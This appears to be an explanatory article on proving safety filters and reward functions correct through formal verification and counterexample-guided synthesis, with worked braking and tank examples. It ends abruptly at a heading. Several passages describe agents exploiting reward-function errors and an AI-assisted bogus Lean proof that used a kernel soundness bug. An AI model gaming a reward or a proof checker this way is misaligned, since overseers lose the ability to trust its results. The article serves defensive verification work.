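# Synthesising safety filters and reward functions that are proved correct for every input

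## What it means to prove a program correct for every input

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program meets a stated requirement on every input it may receive. Program synthesis automatically constructs a program that meets such a requirement. Researchers now apply both to safety filters and reward functions, which are components of AI and control systems. A safety filter checks each action that a controller or an agent proposes, and blocks or replaces those that fail. A reward function is the code that scores an agent's behaviour during training. Both are usually short programs, but an error in either can cause the much larger system around it to fail.

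### Testing and proof on one short function

The following function comes from a bug report, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published in April 2026. A program has to reserve memory for n bytes of data and a 24-byte header, so it computes

size(n) = 24 + n

where n and the result are 64-bit whole numbers, from 0 to 2^64 − 1. The reserved block should never be smaller than the data: size(n) ≥ n.

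The function fails only on the 24 largest values of n, because 64-bit arithmetic wraps round to 0 after 2^64 − 1. For n = 2^64 − 1, the result is 23. A tester who tries 0, 1, 1,000 and a few million random values sees the function pass each time, since each uniformly random value has about one chance in 10^18 of exposing the error. A tester who has met wraparound before will try the largest value straight away, so whether testing finds the error depends on what the tester happens to think of.

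A proof has to cover all 2^64 values of n. The usual method is to look for a violation, which here is any 64-bit n for which 24 + n, after wrapping, is less than n. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can determine whether one exists. It is a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula over numbers, bits or arrays true, and supplies such values if they exist. It treats the 64 bits of n as unknowns and rules out large groups of values with each step of reasoning, rather than trying the numbers one at a time. For this function it will return a counterexample, which is a concrete input on which the program breaks the requirement, such as 2^64 − 1.

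Suppose the author now adds the condition that n is at most 2^64 − 25. The solver finds no violation, and because its search covered every value the condition allows, this proves that the program is correct for all of those values.

The condition on n in this example is a precondition, which is what the program may assume about its input. The requirement size(n) ≥ n is a postcondition, which is what the program must guarantee about its output when the precondition holds. Together they form the specification, a machine-readable statement of what the program must satisfy. The input space is the set of values that "every" ranges over, and whoever writes the specification chooses it. The verifier is the tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer. Adding the precondition left the function unrepaired and made its callers responsible for never passing a larger n.

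Specifications of real software have the same form. AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, in Lean, a programming language that also supports computer-checked proofs. One of its main theorems, as given on kirancodes.me, is that compressing any byte array smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing the result returns the original array. There are more than 256 to the power of a billion such arrays, so testing could cover only a negligible fraction of them. The gigabyte limit is a precondition. A later form of the theorem, which Lean (2026) published in June, replaces this fixed limit with the requirement that the array be no larger than a maximum output size that the caller sets.

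### Verification, synthesis and the two quantifiers

In verification the program already exists. Write φ(x, P(x)) for "the specification holds of the input x and of what program P returns on x". The verifier then has to settle a statement with one quantifier:

$$\forall x\;\; \varphi(x, P(x))$$

*Introduction to Program Synthesis*, a set of lecture notes by the computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama, describes a broad family of tools that convert a program into a formula of this kind and then try to show that it holds for all inputs. Such a tool is sound if every program that it reports as correct really is correct. It may be sound and still fail to prove some true statements, in which case the user gets no answer. (The kinds of verifier differ a good deal in how often this happens.)

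In synthesis the program is the unknown, and a second quantifier stands in front of the first:

$$\exists P\; \forall x\;\; \varphi(x, P(x))$$

The synthesiser must produce a single program P that satisfies the specification for every input x, not merely confirm that such a program exists.

*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) gives a one-line example in which the programmer writes y = x * ??, where ?? is a hole to be filled with a whole number, and requires that y equal x + x. The synthesiser must find one constant that works for every x, and the answer is 2. The order of the quantifiers matters. If the requirement were that y equal x * x, each x would have a constant that works, namely x itself, but no single constant would work for every x. The synthesiser needs a single constant because it must fix the program before the inputs are known.

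A compiler also turns a description into a program, but it applies fixed transformation rules on a schedule, whereas a synthesiser searches for a program that satisfies the requirements (Solar-Lezama, 2018). Machine learning involves search too, but for a function that fits a set of data, and only within a tightly prescribed family such as linear classifiers or neural networks. Synthesis works with more general classes of programs and has traditionally aimed to match the specification exactly. The distinction between synthesis and machine learning has since become less clear, and a synthesis procedure can use a neural network to propose candidate programs.

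Two quantifiers are much harder to handle than one. An SMT solver is good at finding values that make a formula true, and it can handle a single "for all" by searching for a violation, as in the memory example. When "there is" comes before "for all", checking each candidate program is a complete verification problem. A wrong candidate fails on some input, but that failure may not reveal much about which candidate to try next.

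Kim (2024), in *Program Synthesis is $\Sigma_3^0$-Complete*, makes the difference between verification and synthesis exact for a small programming language with loops and whole numbers of any size. Logicians rank problems by how many alternating quantifiers over infinite ranges it takes to state them. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program stops on a given input, is on the first level. Proving that a program stops and behaves safely on all inputs is on the second, and synthesis is on the third. Even a machine that could answer every verification question instantly could not solve synthesis in general. It could check candidate programs one by one and stop at the first correct one, but if no correct program existed it would run for ever. Kim also shows that synthesis from a finite list of examples is only on the first level, which helps to explain why practical tools so often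 work from examples.

Practical tools also limit the programs and inputs they consider to finite sets, so a search must eventually end, but these sets can be too large to enumerate. Solar-Lezama reports that even simple partial programs can have 2^32 possible inputs, and some as many as 2^128, while the number of ways to fill the holes easily exceeds 2^300, or about 10^90. Most of the work on filters and rewards starts from the method that made such problems tractable, which is to collect a small set of informative inputs and search for programs that are correct on them.

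Solar-Lezama states that his synthesiser can guarantee the specification only for inputs up to a given bound. In his example of a routine that reverses a linked list, the guarantee covers every value of a test parameter n below a limit N, and he reports that synthesis took under a minute for N = 4. Anyone judging a claim of correctness "for all inputs" should therefore first ask what the input space is.

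### What counts as an input to a filter or a reward function

For a safety filter, an input consists of the system's current state and a proposed action. The output is the action that is carried out.

Suppose a controller fills a tank that holds 100 litres, and at each step it proposes to add between 0 and 10 litres. The filter allows the proposed amount a if the current level h plus a is at most 100, and otherwise replaces a with 0. The specification has a precondition, that h is between 0 and 100, and a postcondition, that the next level is too. It also needs an environment model, which is a formal description of how the world responds to actions. Here the model is a single equation that sets the next level to h plus the filter's output.

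The proof has two cases. If h + a is at most 100, the next level is h + a, which is within the limits. Otherwise, the filter adds nothing and the next level is h, which the precondition requires to be within the limits. Every step therefore ends at a level that meets the precondition for the next step, so the tank never overflows, however long it runs and whatever the controller proposes. An invariant is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside, such as the levels from 0 to 100.

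This argument doesn't depend on how the controller works, so the controller could be a neural network with billions of parameters about which nobody can prove anything useful. The main attraction of a verified filter is that a proof about a few lines of code bounds the behaviour of such a controller. The safety guarantee therefore depends entirely on those few lines.

A reward function takes a state, the action taken in it and the state that followed, and returns a number. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its policy (the rule it uses to choose actions) towards behaviour that earns high numbers. A specification for the tank might require every step that ends above 100 litres to score lower than every step that does not.

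Testing is a weak safeguard for both components. A test on random inputs estimates how often a program fails under ordinary use. But the inputs to a reward function are not random during training, because training pushes the agent towards whatever scores well. If a few odd transitions earn a high reward by mistake, the agent may find them and repeat them. The same can happen with a filter's errors when the agent gains something from getting an action through. An error on one input in a billion may be tolerable in ordinary use, but its rarity offers much less protection when optimisation favours the inputs that trigger it.

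### From Church's problem to program sketching

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem, which is to find a circuit that meets a given requirement on its inputs and outputs, or determine that none exists. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved it in 1969 for systems with finitely many states. Church had not limited the problem to such systems, as *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) points out, but most later research did. The solution treats the problem as an endless game, which *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) describes. In each round the environment supplies an input and the program must respond, and a strategy that wins against every possible environment is a correct program. Around 1980 Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger took a deductive approach, which derives the program from a proof that a suitable output exists. Deductive methods need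 a full logical specification and a full set of axioms for the programming language, and *Program Synthesis Explained* (2015) notes that both may be hard to obtain. Solar-Lezama's program sketching, developed in the 2000s, required less from its users. The programmer writes a partial program with holes and states the requirement as ordinary code (a set of tests or a slow reference version), and a solver fills the holes. Solar-Lezama also describes this as a game, in which a "demonic adversary" picks the inputs and an "angelic player" fills the holes.

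### What every such proof is relative to

A proof of correctness holds only if its assumptions hold. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs in three systems that had machine-checked proofs and kept copies of data consistent across several computers. It found 16: two in specifications, three in the verification tools, and eleven in the thin layer of code that connects the proved part to the network and the operating system. More than eight months of searching revealed none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Three research prototypes are a small sample, so the proportions may not carry over to other software. But the locations of the bugs correspond to the three things that a proof about a filter or a reward function depends on: the specification, the environment model and the trusted tools.

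**The specification.** A proof establishes only what the specification states. In IronFleet, one of the three systems, a duplicated network packet could break the expectation that each request takes effect exactly once, because the specification did not guarantee this. In lean-zip, the theorems covered compression and decompression but not the code that reads the headers of archive files. kirancodes.me reports that 105 million automated test runs produced no memory fault in the proved code, but a 156-byte file that claimed to hold several exabytes of data crashed the archive reader. A specification can also cover the right code but still allow behaviour that its author would reject.

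**The environment model.** The proof about the tank assumes that water enters only through the filter. If rain adds half a litre per step, a full tank overflows even though the filter behaves exactly as proved. Fonseca and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in Chapar, another of the three systems. Its algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over a protocol that can lose or repeat packets. A repeated packet could overwrite new data with old, and a lost one could permanently hide an update from some users.

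Anyone who relies on a proof has to trust the program that checks it. Lean does this checking in a small core called the kernel, and other people have written independent kernels that can recheck its results. Even so, on 28 July Lean (2026) announced that it had fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of "False", from which every other theorem follows. Three days earlier, a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, had appeared online. It was produced with AI assistance and exploited this bug, according to the Lean team's account as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In August, Lean (2026) fixed more bugs of this kind, some of which OpenAI staff had found with the company's internal models. One bogus proof also got past an independent kernel.

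An engineer who proves a filter correct in good faith is unlikely to run into such a bug by accident. The risk is greater if a language model writes the proofs and is rewarded for any proof the checker accepts. A second, independent checker is then an easy precaution, though the August episode shows that it can fail too.

The tools also include whatever runs the program once the proof is finished. The function size(n) = 24 + n is part of Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on, and no theorem about lean-zip covers it. The runtime uses this function to allocate memory for byte arrays. If a ZIP file's header gives the data size as 2^64 − 1, the runtime reserves about 23 bytes and then tries to read far more than that into them.

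## How the counterexample loop works, with a worked example

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) is a loop between a learner, which proposes programs, and a verifier, which looks for inputs on which they fail. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, by Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, presented the loop in 2006 as the synthesis method behind Sketch, their system for program sketching. "Inductive" means that the learner generalises from individual inputs. The verifier then determines whether the proposed program works on all the others.

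### The four steps

1. Start a list of stored inputs. One random input is enough.
2. The learner proposes a candidate program that meets the specification on every stored input. If no such program exists, the loop stops and reports this.
3. The verifier searches the whole input space for an input on which the candidate breaks the specification. If it proves that there is none, the loop stops and returns the candidate.
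4. If the verifier finds a violating input, add this counterexample to the list and go back to step 2.

The synthesis problem has two quantifiers, ∃P ∀x φ(x, P(x)), and neither solver call in the loop has to deal with both. In step 2 the inputs x₁ to xₖ are known values, so "for all x" shrinks to a finite list of conditions on the program:

$$\exists P\;\; \varphi(x_1, P(x_1)) \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi(x_k, P(x_k))$$

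In step 3 the program is known, so "there is a P" disappears and only the input is unknown:

$$\exists x\;\; \neg\varphi(x, P(x))$$

Both are searches for values that make a formula true, so an SMT solver can do either. Solar-Lezama's group did both with SAT solvers, which do the same job for formulas whose variables can only be true or false.

The guarantee comes entirely from the last call to the verifier. A program that passes step 3 is correct for every input, even if the learner that produced it relies on guesses or heuristics, or has bugs. An auditor can therefore ignore how the learner found the filter and repeat only the final check.

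### A braking rule in three rounds

A car travels at v metres per second, where v is between 0 and 20, and an obstacle stands d metres ahead. The brakes reduce its speed by 5 m/s every second. A driving program proposes to hold the current speed for one more second, and a safety filter either allows this or applies the brakes.

If the filter allows it, the car covers v metres during that second and then needs v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres to stop. The specification is that the filter may allow the proposal only if

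$$d \ge v + \frac{v^2}{10}$$

The learner fills in the missing number c in a program template, "allow if d is at least c·v", where c is a positive whole number. The car covers a distance of c·v in c seconds, so the learner is choosing a safe gap in seconds.

The learner always proposes the smallest c that fits the stored inputs. The specification only forbids unsafe actions, so a filter with c = 1,000 would also satisfy it but would brake in almost every situation. The order in which the learner tries candidates therefore determines how permissive the filter is, meaning how many of the safe actions it lets through.

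A counterexample here is a pair (v, d) that the filter allows even though the distance is too short. To block that pair, the next candidate must have c·v greater than d, so each counterexample rules out every c up to d/v. Suppose the list of stored inputs starts empty.

| Round | Candidate | Verifier's result | What the learner can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c = 1 | v = 20, d = 20 is allowed, but 60 m are needed | c must exceed 1 |
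| 2 | c = 2 | v = 20, d = 40 is allowed, but 60 m are needed | c must exceed 2 |
| 3 | c = 3 | no violating input exists | the rule is proved |

In the third round the verifier searches for a speed between 0 and 20 m/s and a distance that satisfy both d ≥ 3v and d < v + v²/10. Together these give 3v < v + v²/10, or 20v < v², which holds only when v is above 20, outside the input space. The rule "allow if d is at least 3v", which the loop reached using two stored inputs, is therefore correct for every speed up to 20 m/s and every distance, at least for a car that really does brake at 5 m/s².

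The rule is also overcautious. At 10 m/s it requires 30 m, where 20 m would suffice. The distance needed curves upward with speed, so a straight line that is high enough at 20 m/s lies well above the curve at lower speeds. No smaller c would be safe, so the template causes the overcaution and more rounds would not fix it. A template with two gaps, "allow if d is at least a·v + b·v²", contains the exact rule, with a = 1 and b = 1/10. But it also gives the learner a larger space to search, and the learner needs a better instruction than "take the smallest".

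### What the learner can propose

A template can have several holes. Solar-Lezama gives the example of finding the lowest 0 in a 32-bit word. A known trick does this in three instructions, but a programmer may remember only that it involves adding a constant, a negation and a bitwise "and". The programmer writes ~(x + ??) & (x + ??), with ?? for each forgotten constant, and supplies as the specification a slow loop that inspects the bits one by one. Sketch fills the holes with 0 and 1 in under a second. Given a specification for the lowest 1 instead, it completes the same template with different constants.

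Holes can also stand for choices between pieces of code. If a program branches on a hole that can be 0 or 1, the learner chooses which branch to keep by filling the hole. Sketch lets programmers package such choices as "generators", and a generator that refers to itself defines a grammar, a set of rules for building expressions out of smaller ones. For the braking filter, a grammar could define a distance threshold as v, a constant, or the sum or product of two thresholds. This grammar includes both the straight-line rule and the exact rule, along with many useless ones such as v·v·v + 7. Limiting the nesting depth keeps the set of possible expressions finite if the constants come from a finite list.

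Syntax-guided synthesis is the general name for problems in which the user supplies both a logical specification and a restriction of this kind. The restriction makes the search feasible, but the user can get it wrong. Solar-Lezama reports that programmers easily leave out an option that the solution needs, and that finding an error in a partial program can be harder than finding one in a complete program.

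Given a grammar, the most direct learner tries every program, short ones before long ones. *Program Synthesis Explained* counts the candidates for a tiny language with two variables, addition and subtraction. There are 2 programs at depth 0, 8 at depth 1, 200 at depth 2 and 88,200 at depth 3. Most of them are redundant. If two expressions give the same outputs on every stored input, the learner needs to keep only one of them as a building block. In work on cache coherence protocols, which keep copies of data in a multiprocessor consistent, this pruning cut the search space by a factor of nearly 100 at depth 10. However, x + y and x − y give the same outputs if every stored input has y = 0, and a new counterexample can separate them, so the learner must be able to recover what it discarded.

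A learner can also be a statistical model that does not check whether its proposals are correct. In *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis*, Polgreen, Abboud and Kroening (2020) trained a neural network on about 29 million random programs, each with ten input-output examples, and used it as the learner. The task was to find loop invariants, which are conditions that stay true each time a program goes round a loop. At each call the network produced up to 100 likely programs. A quick check selected those that fitted the stored examples, and an SMT solver then tried to verify them.

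The network solved 12 benchmark problems with a single attempt and 21 when it received counterexamples as feedback. A conventional CEGIS implementation solved 23, and the SMT solver CVC4, using its own synthesis method, solved 53. The network was small and the results are six years old, so the gain from feedback matters more now than the scores. The network also solved five problems that the conventional loop missed, which suggests that the two tried different candidate solutions.

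A language model can also propose the candidates. It receives the specification, the failed candidate and the counterexample as text, and returns new code. Nobody has to write a template, because the model can draw on anything it has learned about programming. A proof of the result is as reliable as before, because it still comes from the verifier.

The loop loses two properties when the learner is a network or a language model. A solver in step 2 returns only programs that are right on all the stored inputs, whereas a model may repeat an old mistake or fail on an input that an earlier candidate handled correctly. Running each proposal on the stored inputs first, as Polgreen and colleagues did, catches these errors and takes little computation. A solver that finds no candidate has also shown that the template contains none, but a model's failure to produce one doesn't show whether a correct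 program exists, and this loss is harder to repair.

### How large the search is, and how few inputs it takes

The case for CEGIS rests mainly on experience. The underlying assumption is that, for most partial programs, any candidate that is correct on a certain small set of inputs is correct on every input. Solar-Lezama calls this the bounded observation hypothesis. His example is a routine that removes an element from a doubly linked list. There are very many possible lists, but only four cases differ in a way that matters: removal from the middle, from the head, from the tail and from a list with one element. CEGIS finds these cases through counterexamples, so nobody has to list them in advance.

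The following selection from the 2006 tests by Solar-Lezama and colleagues shows how many rounds Sketch needed. A problem with n input bits and m bits in its holes has 2^n possible inputs and 2^m ways to fill the holes.

| Task | Input bits | Bits in the holes | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a polynomial | 15 | 90 | 4 |
| Fast multiplication (Karatsuba's method) | 12 | 63 | 8 |
| Parity of a word | 32 | 45 | 24 |
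| Logarithm to base 2 | 24 | 429 | 52 |
| Reversing the bits of a word | 64 | 522 | 59 |
| Checksum by table lookup | 32 | 8,192 | 511 |

The loop finished the logarithm task in 52 rounds, although the task has about 17 million inputs and 2^429 possible completions. Solar-Lezama and colleagues conclude that the number of counterexamples grows with the number of bits in the holes, not with the size of the input space. Their parity results fit this less well, because widening the input from 4 bits to 32 raised the number of rounds from 4 to 24 even though the holes stayed at 45 bits. Solar-Lezama later tested the relationship more carefully on 30 problems. The logarithm of the number of distinct candidates accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in rounds, and on the fitted line one extra round corresponded to a candidate space about 2^15 times larger.

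The largest case is a part of the AES encryption standard. Fast implementations replace most of the arithmetic in each round of encryption with lookup tables, and the programmer normally has to derive the formula for the tables and write a separate program to generate them. Solar-Lezama left the tables blank for Sketch to fill. They hold 32,768 bits, which gives 2^32,768 possibilities. Sketch needed 655 iterations of the loop, so each counterexample settled about 50 bits on average. The two solvers ran for about 80 minutes, and verification took more than four-fifths of that time. The finished code ran within 10% of the speed of a hand-optimised version.

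The hypothesis can fail, as it did for one of Solar-Lezama's benchmarks, which implements the addition of two 4-bit numbers as a single table with every entry blank. Each input gives information about only one entry, so the loop had to go through every possible input. A filter made of a large table of unrelated permissions would behave the same way. The braking rule is at the opposite extreme, because one number governs every input.

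Solar-Lezama also compared the loop with general solvers that accept both quantifiers at once. 2clsQ, which won a 2006 competition for such solvers, solved only the easiest of four problems, taking 94 seconds where Sketch took 0.1. Quantor, a 2008 winner, was about as fast as Sketch on two problems and ran out of memory on the other two. This is weak evidence about solvers in general, because there were only four problems and Solar-Lezama, who designed Sketch, chose them. He does not expect CEGIS to outperform other solvers on arbitrary formulas. It has an advantage on partial programs in which a few inputs determine the answer.

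### When the loop must end, and the ways it can fail

If every call to the learner and the verifier ends, the loop must end when there are finitely many candidates, because each counterexample permanently eliminates at least the candidate it refutes. The loop must also end when there are finitely many inputs, because every new candidate is right on all the stored inputs, so the verifier can't return the same input twice. In either case, the loop may still take too long to be useful, since the limit on the number of rounds may be as high as 2^300.

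The loop has four possible outcomes, one of which is a verified program. In another, the learner runs out of candidates. Suppose the template for the braking filter had allowed only c = 1 and c = 2. Two counterexamples would eliminate both, and the loop would report that no solution exists. This would prove only that the template contains no solution. The same thing happens if the specification requires more than the template can express. Suppose the filter must also allow every safe proposal. Then it must block the pair v = 20, d = 59, which requires c to be above 2.95, and allow the pair v = 10, d = 20, which requires c to be at most 2. These two stored inputs rule out every straight-line rule, so the two-gap template is needed.

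Such a report can also result from the tool's settings. Sketch limits how often a loop in the program may repeat, and it can miss an existing solution if that limit is too low. The user can inspect the stored inputs, which together contain the conflict, and then decide whether to widen the template, raise a limit or relax the specification.

The loop may also run out of time. In the AES case, the average verification call took about 5 seconds for most of the run but about 50 seconds in the last ten rounds, even after a switch to a solver that handled hard problems better. This may be because late candidates are nearly right, so they have few violating inputs left to find, and the final call has to rule out all of them. A timeout leaves the current candidate neither proved nor refuted, however many earlier counterexamples it handles correctly. The stored inputs are still valid, so a second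 attempt can start from them.

Finally, the loop may refine its answer forever, which can happen only if there are infinitely many candidates. Suppose c in the braking rule can be any real number, and the learner tries 2, then 2.9, then 2.99 and so on. Each value fails at v = 20, and every counterexample has a ratio d/v below 3, so another wrong candidate always fits all the counterexamples so far. The learner never reaches c = 3, which is correct. In an example from Solar-Lezama, no correct answer exists. The hole is a single whole number of unlimited size whose binary digits must alternate between 0 and 1 without end. Each counterexample fixes another digit, but some larger number always fits, so the loop runs forever without showing that the task is impossible.

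The usual remedy is to make the candidate space finite and enlarge it only when necessary. Sketch first restricts the range of each hole, then widens it if synthesis fails. Polgreen and colleagues could not fully use this remedy because their network sometimes repeated mistakes and their program discarded old counterexamples to keep the examples consistent. They say their loop is not guaranteed to terminate, and they stopped each run after ten minutes.

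In one variant of the loop, used when checking a candidate against the full specification takes too much computation, the verifier looks for a second program that also fits all the stored inputs but gives a different output on some other input. An existing implementation supplies the correct output for that input, and the pair becomes a new example. The loop stops when only one program in the template fits. *Program Synthesis Explained* describes this as a race, because the loop may narrow the template to one program before finding an input that would rule that program out too. Even a normal ending is therefore not a proof, and the program still needs a final check against the specification.

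### Which counterexample the verifier returns

A failed candidate usually has many violating inputs, and the verifier may return any of them. Suppose c in the braking rule now starts at 1.0 and increases in steps of 0.1. If the verifier always returns v = 20 with the smallest distance that the filter allows, the first counterexample is d = 20, which rules out c = 1.0 but no higher value. The learner then tries 1.1, the verifier returns d = 22, and this continues through c = 2.9, so the learner needs twenty counterexamples to reach 3.0. If the verifier instead returns v = 20, d = 59 at the start, that input rules out every c up to 2.95, and the learner's next proposal is 3.0.

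Both verifiers are correct and lead to the same rule, but the amount of work differs greatly. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) studies the more basic question of whether the kind of counterexample affects what a learner can find at all. In its model, a program is the set of whole numbers it accepts as inputs, and the family of possible programs is infinite. In each round the learner may receive a number that belongs to the correct set, called a positive example, and a number that its candidate wrongly accepts, which is a counterexample. The learner succeeds if, after finitely many rounds, it settles on the correct set and never leaves it, even if it doesn't know that it has succeeded. One method is more powerful than another if it succeeds on more families of programs.

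Jha and Seshia compared three restricted verifiers with one that may return any counterexample, both for learners that can store everything and for learners with finite memory.

| What the verifier returns | Unlimited memory | Finite memory |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest counterexample | equally powerful | equally powerful |
| Only counterexamples below a fixed bound | less powerful | less powerful |
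| Only counterexamples smaller than some positive example already seen | less powerful | neither more nor less powerful |

Smallest counterexamples add no power, even though engineers put effort into verifiers that return short, simple failures. The proof shows that a learner given an arbitrary counterexample n can find the smallest one itself. It tests the smaller numbers in order, by proposing programs that each accept a single number, until it finds one that is wrong. This takes up to n extra calls, which the theorem does not count, so the question of speed remains open, as Jha and Seshia note. In the braking example, the smallest distance at 20 m/s was the least informative choice available. Small counterexamples are still useful because they are easier for a person to read.

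A verifier that checks inputs only up to a fixed bound can prevent the learner from ever finding the right program. Jha and Seshia's proof uses programs that accept every number above some threshold. If the thresholds all lie beyond the verifier's bound, the verifier gives the same answers for each, and the learner cannot tell them apart however much memory it has. The braking filter would have the same problem if the verifier examined only speeds up to 10 m/s. The verifier would accept c = 2, which is exactly enough at 10 m/s, and the filter would then allow a car at 20 m/s to continue with 40 m left when it needs 60 m.

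Such bounds are common. For most of Solar-Lezama's benchmarks on whole numbers, the verifier covered only the values from 0 to 8. The resulting programs were correct in general, but he could establish this only by examining them by hand. His benchmarks on fixed-width words did not have this problem, because the verifier could cover every possible word.

The last row of the table models a habit from industrial testing, where engineers simulate a system for about as long as the longest run known to be good, or make small changes to good runs and look for failures. Such a verifier is useless when every mistake is larger than every correct case. For example, if the correct set is all the numbers up to some limit, a candidate whose limit is too high is wrong only about numbers above the correct limit, which this verifier never checks. The verifier can still help a learner with finite memory, because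 its answers depend on which positive examples have appeared. A learner that no longer stores those examples can recover them by deliberately proposing wrong programs and observing which errors come back. This advantage disappears once the learner has room to store the examples itself, so it is not much of a reason to build a verifier this way.

When the family of programs is finite, as it is in most practical systems, the loop is certain to succeed in principle, and the main concern is how many rounds it takes. Jha and Seshia prove that solving such problems with the fewest possible queries is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Each counterexample eliminates some of the wrong programs, and choosing the fewest counterexamples that eliminate them all is the set cover problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

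They also give a lower limit for tasks in which exactly one program is correct. No loop of this kind can guarantee to use fewer examples than the family's teaching dimension, which is the number an ideal teacher would need to single out the program that is hardest to identify. Suppose that c = 3.0 were the only acceptable value in the braking template. Two examples would identify it: v = 20, d = 59 must be blocked, and v = 20, d = 60 must be allowed. If c moved in steps of 0.001, two examples would still be enough, with the blocked distance closer to 60, but the verifier that returned the smallest distance would need 2,000 counterexamples. In some other families, even the ideal teacher has to rule out the wrong programs one by one.

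For a rule with a threshold, the verifier can get closer to the ideal teacher by looking for the violating input that the candidate allows by the widest margin. With c = 1.0 and distances in whole metres, that input is v = 20, d = 59. The verifier must then solve an optimisation problem in each round instead of stopping at the first violation, so each call may take longer, and the method saves time overall only if it eliminates enough rounds.

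## Choosing how to search for violating inputs

The choice of verifier for the counterexample loop depends mainly on the arithmetic in the program, the specification and the environment model. For example, checking a filter that adds whole numbers requires a different tool than checking a filter that takes the cosine of an angle. Tools also differ in how much a "yes" answer guarantees.

### False acceptances and missing answers

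An unsound verifier sometimes accepts a false claim, so a faulty filter can be deployed with a supposed proof that it is correct. If the verifier is incomplete, it sometimes fails to prove a true claim, and the user has to spend more time or settle for a simpler and less permissive filter.

The loop magnifies any unsoundness in the verifier, because the learner keeps proposing candidates until the verifier accepts one. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of faulty candidates, and the learner proposes 100 faulty candidates before its first correct one. If the errors are independent, the chance that the loop stops on a faulty candidate is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

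An incomplete verifier may reject a correct program because it cannot prove it, and this limits the choice of training method. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write programs for Verus, a sound but incomplete verifier for Rust code. They fine-tuned the model only on programs that Verus accepted, and avoided training methods that penalise rejected programs, because some of those programs may be correct.

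### Solvers for bits and linear arithmetic

An SMT solver can in principle answer every question about fixed-width integers, as in the memory example, because there are finitely many inputs. When it fails, it has usually run out of time, often while multiplying or dividing wide numbers.

Linear arithmetic allows sums of real variables with constant multipliers, comparisons between such sums, and combinations of these with "and", "or" and "not". Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, used it to verify networks whose neurons compute max(0, b), where b is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. This function is known as ReLU. The output a of such a neuron is the only value that satisfies

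$$a \ge 0 \;\wedge\; a \ge b \;\wedge\; (a = 0 \vee a = b)$$

Their example is a network with two hidden neurons, which computes

$$N(x) = -\max(0,\, 2x+8) + 5\max(0,\, -3x-7) + 2$$

The requirement is that an input of 0 or less gives an output of 0 or less. The solver looks for an x ≤ 0 with N(x) > 0, and one solution is x = −3, since N(−3) = 10. If no such x existed, the solver would return "unsat" (unsatisfiable), and the requirement would hold for every real x. That result would be a proof because a sound solver never returns "unsat" when a solution exists, a property that Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2025) highlight in *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models*.

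### Nonlinear functions and near misses

Formulas for braking distance contain the polynomial term v², and the equations for pendulums and vehicles contain sines and cosines. Edwards and colleagues recommend the solver Z3 for polynomials, and dReal, iSat3 or cvc5 for other functions. Exact methods exist for polynomials over the real numbers, but the computation they need grows very quickly with the number of variables. No algorithm can decide every formula that contains sines and unbounded inputs.

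dReal avoids this problem by allowing a tolerance. It is a delta-complete solver, a type that *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) describes. The user sets bounds on every variable and chooses a small number δ. The solver starts with a box that contains all the inputs and computes the range of values that each expression can take there. If the ranges show that some condition must fail, it discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats. If it discards every box, it returns "unsat", which is exact. If a tiny box survives, it returns "delta-sat", which means only that some values satisfy a looser version of the formula, in which each condition has a tolerance of δ.

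A delta-sat answer may therefore be spurious. Consider the braking rule proved earlier, "allow if d is at least 3v". A violation would need d ≥ 3v and d < v + v²/10. At v = 20 and d = 60, the first condition holds and the second only just fails, because both of its sides equal 60. With δ = 0.001, the solver can count this pair as a solution and return delta-sat, even though the rule has no violations. If the rule required one more centimetre, d ≥ 3v + 0.01, no pair would be close enough to a violation to count, and the solver could return unsat.

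The 2012 paper defends the tolerance by arguing that a system can hardly count as safe in practice if a tiny perturbation would make it unsafe. This is fair for the braking rule, since a centimetre is small compared with the error of most distance sensors. The argument is weaker for conditions that inherently have no slack, such as a requirement that a function be 0 at one point and positive everywhere around it.

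*Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extended the method to formulas that contain "for all", so the solver can search for a controller as well as check one. The procedure runs a counterexample loop inside the solver.

### Sum-of-squares certificates

A polynomial that equals a sum of squares can't be negative. If an optimiser finds the squares, anyone can check the result by multiplying out. For the braking rule, the claim is that 3v is at least v + v²/10, or equivalently that 2v − v²/10 is at least 0, for speeds from 0 to 20. One identity settles it:

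$$2v - \frac{v^2}{10} = \frac{1}{10}\, v\,(20 - v)$$

Both v and 20 − v are at least 0 on the input space, so their product is too. In larger problems, sums of squares replace the constant 1/10, and the optimiser has to find all their coefficients.

The method covers only polynomials, and it is incomplete because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares. More seriously, the optimiser works in floating-point arithmetic. It may return 0.0999998 instead of 1/10, and then the identity holds only approximately. Edwards and colleagues call such methods "numerically sensitive and generally unsound". To get a proof, the engineer has to round the coefficients to fractions and recheck the identity in exact arithmetic.

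### Splitting a neural network into cases

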